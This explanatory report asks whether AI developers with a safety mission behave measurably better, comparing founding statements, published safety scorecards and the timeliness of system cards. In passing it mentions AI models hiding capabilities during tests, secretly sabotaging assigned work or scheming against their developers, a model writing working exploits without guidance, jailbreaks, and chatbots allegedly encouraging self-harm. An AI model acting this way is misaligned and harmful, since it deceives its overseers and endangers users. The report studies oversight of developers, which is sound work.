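# Do safety-branded AI developers behave measurably better than other frontier developers?

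## Which companies are compared, and what counts as a safety founding mission

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of the day. It trains a neural network on a very large collection of text, code and images for weeks or months, using thousands of specialised chips, and then trains it further on feedback so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The model can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company decides when to release the model and to whom, and outsiders usually see little of it before then.

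Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind either began with a mission to make advanced AI safe or publicly claim one today. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers compete with them in much the same markets. Customers, job applicants and legislators may want to know whether companies with such a mission behave better, because a company can easily advertise a mission that outsiders have trouble checking against its conduct.

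The potential harm from AI has grown quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale technological risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index describes Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50. The Institute also points to a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Other industries became safer by learning from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI developers can rely on the same method, because some harms could be irreversible, dangerous abilities may appear without warning, a model might hide what it can do during a test,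 and competition rewards speed.

### Nine companies and their first statements

The comparison covers the nine companies that the Institute graded in July 2026.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In its early years they summed up its purpose as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with another of its research teams, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

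OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that would benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could do damage on a scale hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

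Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" in its first funding announcement, in May 2021. It planned to make large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to build human feedback more closely into their training. Its stated goals also included more capable and more general systems, so Anthropic set out from the start to build the technology as well as study its dangers.

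Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023. According to its website, the company aimed to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business now trades as SpaceXAI, though the Institute still lists it as xAI.

Facebook, now Meta, opened its AI research lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun to advance the field through open research. In 2025 Meta moved its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg described the goal as personal superintelligence for everyone.

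Mistral began in Paris in 2023. Its founders, Arthur Mensch from DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta, promised open models and a European alternative to the closed American ones.

DeepSeek also dates from 2023. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in Hangzhou to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The company describes its motive as curiosity.

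Alibaba's Qwen team has no founding charter of its own. Alibaba Cloud launched the Qwen models in 2023 as a commercial product for other firms and Alibaba's own apps.

Z.ai started in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, with the stated ambition of making machines think like people. It changed its name to Z.ai in 2025.

### Three tests of "safety-branded"

A developer is safety-branded if its founding statements or current public identity present AI safety as a main reason it exists. There are at least three ways to decide which developers qualify.

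A company could count as having a safety founding mission because of its founding documents, its current statements, or its founders' decision to leave another developer they thought careless about safety. A company writes its founding documents before it has any record to defend, so its later conduct cannot have shaped them. Its current statements are more relevant to present behaviour but much easier to fake. The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from what those companies do, and that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Resigning is better evidence of conviction than a slogan because founders give something up to do it, but the public learns their motives secondhand, and the earliest companies had no rival for their founders to leave.

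Anthropic comes closest to passing all three. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine more recruits from OpenAI. A summary of the newspaper report by Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, attributes the split to disagreement over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion, and to tension between research and commercial interests. That disagreement may well have been about safety, the reason usually given for the departures, but the two descriptions are not identical. Anthropic's later announcements, including the one for its $580 million funding round, repeat the phrase "AI safety and research company".

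**OpenAI after its restructuring.** OpenAI passes the founding-documents test clearly enough, although its own website now understates this. In the website's copy of the 2015 announcement, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprinted the press release on the day it came out, and there the sentence ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the longer wording from OpenAI's website a day later, so someone removed "safely" afterwards. Even with the word restored, the announcement gives more space to open publication and freedom from shareholders than to safety.

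OpenAI's 2018 Charter is much stronger evidence. In it, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

The present-statement test is the first to cause difficulty. American nonprofits must describe their mission to the tax authority every year, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024. The early ones say that OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2021 OpenAI changed this to a goal of developing and deploying safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added that its AI would benefit humanity "safely". In the filing for 2024, *Form 990* (2025), OpenAI replaced all of this with one sentence stating that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI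 changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) states that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but its own list of the wordings has the word only for 2022 and 2023. Every earlier filing did mention safe AI in some form.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it will be hard to hold the boards to account for safety when the mission does not mention it. The strongest reply is that the current mission sentence has been in OpenAI's Charter since 2018, next to an undertaking to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". In 2025 OpenAI kept the goal but removed the reference to safety from the one document the tax authority can hold it to. On the day the restructuring closed, board chair Taylor (2025) insisted in *Built to benefit everyone* that the mission was unchanged and that the nonprofit remained in control. OpenAI had also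 promised that the new company's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions, but this is a weak guarantee when the mission does not mention safety. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported a firmer safeguard, a nonprofit veto over new model releases, which came out of agreements with two state attorneys general.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out OpenAI's current thinking under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety has no heading of its own but appears under the others, as a duty to prevent catastrophic harm, a need for technical work on alignment (making a model's aims match its designers' intentions), and an expectation that developers will sometimes have to solve safety problems together before going further. *Our principles* omits the promise to stop and assist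 a rival, although the Charter containing it was still online in June 2026. OpenAI's public policy page listed the same five principles in September 2026. On this evidence, OpenAI still claims a safety purpose, but a weaker one than it claimed in 2018. It fails the departure test because, although Sutskever came from Google, the founders did not present OpenAI as a protest against a former employer's safety record.

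On paper, Google's DeepMind has the weakest claim to a safety founding mission of the three companies usually compared. Its early slogan was about intelligence and did not mention safety. The case for including it rests on its people. Co-founder Shane Legg called AI a leading risk to humanity soon after the company began, and the press reported in 2014 that the founders had asked Google for an ethics board as part of the sale. Metz and McBride note that its chief executive signed a 2023 letter of caution from the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential dangers from AI. DeepMind now describes its mission as building AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity.

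That last statement comes from the laboratory, but Google is responsible for much of the conduct. Google's mission is to organise the world's information. It puts the Gemini models into search, phones and office software, and it speaks for the laboratory when legislators propose new rules. Google DeepMind therefore passes the present-statement test only if one treats the laboratory as the company. It fails the departure test because its founders had no earlier frontier developer to leave.

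**xAI**'s founding website gave a scientific goal. Musk made the safety claim two days later in a live audio talk, arguing that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Hagy, 2023, *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*) because an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He had also accused OpenAI and Google of ignoring risks to humans (FBC News, 2023, *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe*). xAI took on the director of the Center for AI Safety as an adviser. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member, was skeptical, telling Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at Musk signing a call for a six-month pause while speeding up his own project.

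Hagy reports that Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after the other founders refused to let him take control. Fortune reported a few months later that he left after raising concerns about AI. Both accounts may be true, but only the second would meet the departure test. Whatever Musk intended for xAI in 2023, little of it remains in how the company describes itself. Quartz reports that xAI had given up its status as a public-benefit corporation by May 2024, and SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* describes the mission as providing tools that help researchers make discoveries.

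None of the other five companies passes any test. Mistral's founders left DeepMind and Meta, but they did so to build open models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also complained that Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk.

| Company | Safety in the founding documents | Safety as a main purpose now | Founders left another developer over safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Largely, with commercial direction also at issue |
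| OpenAI | Yes | Partly; no longer in the mission sentence | No |
| Google DeepMind | Only in the founders' views | Yes for the laboratory, no for Google | No |
| xAI | Only in the founder's remarks | No | Disputed |
| Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai | No | No | No |

### Three groupings, fixed in advance

The table shows three defensible ways to decide which companies count as safety-branded. The standard grouping includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and treats either a founding statement or a current public identity as enough. The narrow grouping keeps only Anthropic, the one company with a reasonable claim to the label under every test. The wide grouping adds xAI to the standard three, because it counts a founder's public claim to offer a safer alternative as branding, regardless of what the company did later.

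An analyst has to decide which companies count as safety-branded before looking at any score. Even if the nine companies' grades had nothing to do with their missions, someone who chose the group after seeing the grades could probably find a reason to include only the top three. They could exclude OpenAI because of its restructuring if its grades fell, or exclude xAI if it did badly by deciding that Musk never meant its stated mission. Either choice sounds sensible by itself, but would create the gap that the comparison is supposed to test for. Using good practice as an entry requirement causes a similar problem. If a company had to publish a safety policy to count as safety-branded, the finding that safety-branded companies publish safety policies would be true by definition.

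The companies can no longer be grouped without knowledge of their grades, because the Future of Life Institute has already published four editions of them. The next best option is to classify all nine companies by the same rule, using only statements of purpose, and to report the results under each grouping. A gap that appears under one grouping but not the others is weaker evidence that the mission matters. Under the narrow grouping, which contains only Anthropic, anything peculiar to that company will look like an effect of its mission. A permutation test is also less able to show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because there are only nine ways to pick one company out of nine, compared with 84 ways to pick three.

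### The documents and promises under comparison

A system card, also called a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a new model. It covers only that model at the time of release, and reports what the model can do, which safety tests it went through and what safeguards the developer added.

A safety framework is a standing policy that covers models not yet built. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework. Stelling and colleagues divide the contents into four parts: identifying risks, analysing them and setting how much risk is acceptable, reducing them, and deciding who in the company has authority over these steps. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the framework requires specified protections, and the company should pause if they are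 not ready. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to supply one.

Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have built their reputations largely on such releases. They complicate any comparison because outsiders can examine an open model without asking permission, a kind of transparency no system card provides. But outsiders can also strip out the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

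Sixteen companies made the voluntary Seoul commitments at an international AI summit in May 2024, and others joined later. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, to say what level of severe risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that published frameworks afterwards. Seven of the nine companies compared signed at the start, all except DeepSeek and Alibaba, so signing cannot be used to identify companies with a safety mission.

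### What "measurably better" could mean

Better conduct could mean fuller disclosure. This is the easiest thing to count, since anyone can check whether a developer published a system card and whether it came out with the model or weeks later. It also rewards companies that are good at writing documents. A developer that reports an embarrassing test result does better on this measure than one that ran no test, though it will look worse to a casual reader.

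It could also mean stronger promises, which can be judged by comparing companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues compare them using 65 criteria borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that their method records whether a commitment is present more than how good it is.

Another measure is whether companies keep their promises. This can be checked only if a promise is precise, and Stelling and colleagues found many that were not, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as a pause. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is unusual in naming a possible trigger, a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and outsiders could not tell when the condition had been met.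 Because a company can avoid breaking promises by making none, the share of promises kept means little unless one also knows how demanding they were.

Most people would ultimately care about less harm, but it is the hardest of the four to compare. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will feature in more lawsuits than one with few users, even if the two are equally safe per conversation. Companies that look for misuse and publish what they find will appear to have more of it. There is hardly any record of the worst outcomes to compare, because none of the nine companies has caused a catastrophe of the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A company that had run a 1% chance of causing one every year since 2023 would most likely have the same clean record as a company that had run no risk.

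## What the published scorecards measure and how they rank the companies

A scorecard is a published rating of several developers against one set of criteria. Five scorecards cover enough of the nine companies to help with the comparison. All five rely mainly on documents the companies choose to publish, so they are better evidence of what companies disclose and promise in writing than of whether they keep their promises or do less harm.

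### What each scorecard counts

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in the domains that matched their own expertise.

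The Institute did not weight the indicators within a domain, so one grader could treat an indicator as decisive while another ignored it. It converted the letter grades into numbers on the American college scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0. It then averaged the graders' marks within each domain and averaged the six domains to get an overall score. Existential safety, which has four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

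Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rated one document per company, its safety framework. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for a subject it never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment. Frameworks scored lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". The four parts of a framework each count for a quarter of the total.

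SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered everything a company published, including system cards. It later narrowed the scope to companies' frameworks, partly so that companies would not score higher just for publishing more. This leaves out four of the nine companies, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, because they had no framework to rate. The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026.

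*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only disclosure. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to score what 13 companies tell the public about their flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as training data, human labour, chips and energy. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

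In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what the 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024. They used only the companies' own documents, not leaks or journalism. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the signatories.

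AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates seven companies on how well they are working to prevent extreme risks. Risk assessment makes up 27% of the score, and preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, makes up 21%. The rest covers safety research (14%), preventing misuse (12%), preparing for very strong security (12%), sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%). The scores below are from 13 July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute dates the site's last update to 15 September 2025.

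### The scores side by side

The table gives results for the nine companies and three others that help explain the disagreements. For the Transparency Index, it shows the share of points each company earned on a topic, averaged across fifteen topics. This average differs by a few points from the company's total out of 100 because it gives every topic equal weight, regardless of size.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 (%) | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 (topic average, %) | Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 (%) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (%) |
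|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 | 52 | 80.0 | 27 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 | 38 | 83.3 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind (or Google) | 2.01 | 20 | 40 | 76.7 | 21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 | 37 | 66.7 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 29 | – | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16 | 17 | – | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 33 | – | 1 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 20 | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18 | – | 73.3 | 3 |
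| Amazon | – | 18 | 42 | 66.7 | – |
| IBM | – | – | 93 | 53.3 | – |

The percentages are comparable only within a column. Microsoft has 73% for its White House commitments and 3% from AI Lab Watch, mostly because AI Lab Watch graded more strictly. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any documented step that met a minimum standard, even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Fourteen of the 16 companies have full marks for watermarking, in many cases because they make no audio or images to watermark. AI Lab Watch, by contrast, gave no company more than 12% for preventing misuse, or more than 5% for preparing for extreme security.

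Stelling and colleagues also graded strictly, with a median score of 18%. A company that matched the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%. They ranked the Emirati technology group G42 third, with 24%, but acknowledge that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

Each of the 30 indicators in the White House study is worth 3.3 points, so the margins at the top are small. OpenAI satisfied 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Amazon and Meta satisfied 20 each, and Apple came last with four. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body on frontier AI safety. Their high scores may owe more to their size than to any mission.

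The average score on the Transparency Index is 41 out of 100. IBM leads with 95, followed by the business-software company Writer and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. A middle group ranges from Anthropic, with 46, to Alibaba, with 26. It includes all five Forum members in the index, as well as DeepSeek, with 32. Mistral ranks below this group, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney tie for last place with 14. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from a high one.

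### The Safety Index by domain

The Future of Life Institute's overall scores hide a good deal of variation between domains.

| Company | Winter 2025 overall | Summer 2026 overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
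| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

In all six domains, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better grade than any of the other six companies. This is the strongest single result in favour of the safety-branded group, because the three would take the top three places overall however the six domains were weighted. In information sharing, the weakest of the three is four grade steps ahead of Meta, the best of the other six, but in current harms, safety frameworks and governance the lead is one step.

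The narrow gap in current harms matters because the Institute designed that domain to cover demonstrated outcomes, such as a model's performance on safety benchmarks and the company's response to serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba score a single step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind there, and well above Meta. Only Anthropic scores clearly higher than the rest, with a B-. The Institute regards benchmark results as a floor and thinks the domain understates the true extent of harm, so these similar grades do not show that the companies cause similar amounts of it. They do suggest that the three companies' advantage is larger in what they document than in what outsiders can observe of their products.

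Companies get their lowest grades in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping future systems under control. No company scored above a D in the Winter 2025 edition, The Independent reported, and the best grade is now a D+. The graders found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored above the others because they had published more safety research and supported outside researchers more.

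The changes since winter are easy to overinterpret. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could be tiny, since it scored 2.28 and a C+ begins at 2.3. The Institute's text still gives it a C+ in one place. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and running more tests. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and part of that fall may come from two indicators the Institute added to the current harms domain, which xAI failed. The new indicators cover major incidents and military use, and the incidents the graders cited were real. xAI also did not answer the company survey, although it had done so for the earlier editions.

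The Transparency Index changed its questions far more. Only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged from 2024, and 55 were new. Since 2024, Amazon has lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter questions could easily explain a loss of five or six points. They are a less convincing explanation for the losses at Meta, which lost about half its score, and Mistral, which lost more than two-thirds, because IBM and Writer improved on the same questions.

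Company participation also affects the scores. Stanford CRFM's summary of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74% of the companies the centre approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, so the researchers had to search for their disclosures. That makes Anthropic's place at the top of the middle group more impressive and Mistral's fall a little harder to interpret.

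### Meta and Google DeepMind

In the SaferAI ranking, Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch and the White House study all put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. A reader who saw only the SaferAI ranking might conclude that Meta takes safety slightly more seriously than Google DeepMind, which has a public safety mission.

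Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is mostly due to rounding and weighting. The published scores for the four parts of each framework average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind. Meta scores higher on analysing risks (27% to 21%), governance (15% to 12%) and, by one point, identifying risks. Google DeepMind scores higher on reducing risks (27% to 20%), and would lead overall if that part counted for two-fifths of the total instead of a quarter.

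Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks still differ. Meta's describes concrete threat scenarios, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and explains how a model could contribute to each one. It also makes more detailed promises about monitoring a model after release. Google DeepMind's covers a wider range of dangers, and Stelling and colleagues found it the only one to include all four of the risk areas they recommend. But it contains more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which commit the company to very little.

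The Future of Life Institute's safety frameworks domain is a useful check on SaferAI's ratings because it uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence but has its own panel assign the grades. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. SaferAI also rated the two companies' frameworks close together, but put Meta's slightly ahead.

Google DeepMind's large lead over Meta on AI Lab Watch's scorecard comes from things a framework does not contain. The scorecard gave Google DeepMind 29% and Meta 1% for testing their models for dangerous abilities, and 13% and zero for sharing information about risks. Almost all of Meta's overall score of 5% came from safety research, where Google DeepMind scored twice as high.

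Stelling and colleagues regard the different rankings as complementary, since theirs takes each framework at face value and the others include system cards and research. That seems right. Meta and Google DeepMind are level in SaferAI's ranking, which is the one to use for comparing what companies have promised, but far apart in AI Lab Watch, which is better evidence of what the two had done by mid-2025.

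### How IBM came first

IBM is not among the nine companies because its models are not at the frontier. It scored 95 on the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's three years and more than twice Anthropic's 46.

Most of the difference comes from the 34 indicators on what went into the model. IBM satisfied all of them, Anthropic and OpenAI at most three each, and Mistral none. At least 31 of the 49 points between IBM and Anthropic therefore concern matters such as the sources of training data, the computing power used, and the water and energy that took. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that they treat their computing resources as a competitive secret.

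IBM has less reason to be secretive. It sells to businesses, and it estimates that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, including experiments, which is small compared with the budgets of frontier developers. The four business-focused companies in the index earned, on average, about five times as many points on inputs as the rest. Information about inputs matters to artists, data workers and people who live near data centres, but it is weak evidence about whether a company would notice that its model could help someone build a weapon.

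The index also has ten indicators on risks and how companies reduce them, which a safety mission should affect much more directly. IBM is still first, with nine out of ten. Anthropic and OpenAI have seven each, Google three, DeepSeek two, and Meta and Mistral one each. Alibaba and xAI have none. Among the nine companies, the three safety-branded developers again score highest, although Google leads DeepSeek by only one point.

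These indicators record whether a company told the public about its tests, which a company with a modest model can do easily, but not whether the tests were demanding enough for the model. The White House study focused more on dangerous abilities, security and cooperation with government. IBM satisfied 16 of its 30 indicators, close to the average, but provided no evidence of protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

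### What holds up across the scorecards

Anthropic's position is the most consistent result. The only safety-branded developer under the narrow grouping, it ranks first among the nine companies on four of the five scorecards and second on the White House study, one indicator behind OpenAI. The size of its lead varies more. It is ten points ahead of OpenAI on AI Lab Watch and one point ahead in SaferAI's ratings.

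Whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on the scorecard. OpenAI leads by 13 points on the quality of its framework. Google DeepMind scores higher than OpenAI on AI Lab Watch, largely because of its research output and its score for planning, where OpenAI has zero.

Both companies rank above Meta wherever graders assessed overall safety practice. On general transparency, though, OpenAI's topic average is 38% and Meta's is 37%, and the standard grouping has a clear lead only because of Anthropic. In 2023, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent of the six companies that appear in every edition, but they now rank lowest of the six.

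xAI does badly on all four scorecards that rate it. It is seventh of nine in the Safety Index, joint eighth of twelve in SaferAI's ratings, joint last in the Transparency Index and on 3% in AI Lab Watch. Adding it to the safety-branded developers, as the wide grouping does, lowers the group's average every time.

Agreement between the scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material and people, and a mistake or blind spot in one can easily carry over into another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, which took its method from an earlier edition of the index.

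The scorecards all rely on public documents, which is a bigger problem, particularly for the Chinese companies. Chinese law requires developers to register their algorithms and carry out security assessments before they offer a public service, which gives them less reason to publish voluntary commitments. To reduce this bias, the Future of Life Institute gave its graders a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker read the companies' documents, but could not credit anything a company had told only its regulator.

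## Whether companies publish safety documents on time and in usable detail

Scorecards reduce a year of disclosure to one number. A reader can get more detail by recording five things about each of a company's major releases: whether the company published a system card, how many days after the release the card appeared, which dangers the company tested for, whether it gave its methods and raw results, and whether it reported anything that went badly.

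Publication delay should be measured from the day outsiders can first use a model to the day the first version of its model card appears. Previews and experimental releases should count, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The first version's date can be hard to find because companies often overwrite their cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index, gives only the date of each card's latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, so a reader who relied on it would calculate a delay of three months instead of the actual three weeks or so. Copies saved on release day, by the reader or by a web archive, avoid this problem.

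### Late and missing cards

The table sets the best-known lapses of 2025 beside releases from 2026.

| Model | Released | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Latest version 20 August 2025 | Up to 42 days |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 10 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | About 28 days |
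| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 30 September 2026 | Latest version 13 October 2026 | Up to 13 days |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an awkward case for the standard grouping. On 2 April 2025, a week after the release, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming". The card had still not appeared a week later. At the Seoul summit less than a year earlier, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and how it had assessed their risks. When the card appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called it meagre. Google told Fortune that it would publish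 a fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then release versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity without separate test results, even though they can behave very differently from the base model.

OpenAI skipped the card for GPT-4.1 in the same month, saying it was "not a frontier model". Two months earlier it had released Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, about three weeks before publishing its card. Google made an exemption similar to the one for GPT-4.1: its index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released it "as an experimental model only". Either reason may be sound in a particular case, but a company that decides which of its models need cards can keep a perfect record by exempting more of them.

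xAI's lapse was longer. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, gives the release date as 9 July 2025. Eight days later there was no card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, marked "last updated", so an earlier version may have come out in between. Microsoft ran its own tests and found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). Of all the releases in the table, this may be the one where customers most needed the developer's own results on the first day.

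All three companies improved afterwards, though xAI did so unevenly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November and reports tests similar to those for Grok 4. xAI was then late again with Grok 4.20. AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, a weak source from a certification business, gives a date for developer access four weeks earlier than the one on xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

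The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025), published with the model in November 2025, has more information on training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards. Google DeepMind also wrote a separate report on the model's dangerous abilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, according to 9to5Google, but Google's index shows only that the card was updated on 13 October, so the card could have come out anywhere from zero to 13 days after the announcement.

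OpenAI seems to have dropped its narrow view of which models need a card. It published one for Astra on release day, and on 7 October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update to two smaller models.

Anthropic has no lapse on this scale. The closest involves a companion report to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, on the risk that the model might secretly sabotage the work people give it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company published the report on 10 February 2026, at least four days after the card. The changelog also records corrected test scores and a change to the description of a commitment. Anthropic had described the commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and changed this to "all future frontier models" to match its original wording. The correction narrows the promise, but readers can see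 that Anthropic made it, which they could not have done with Google's index.

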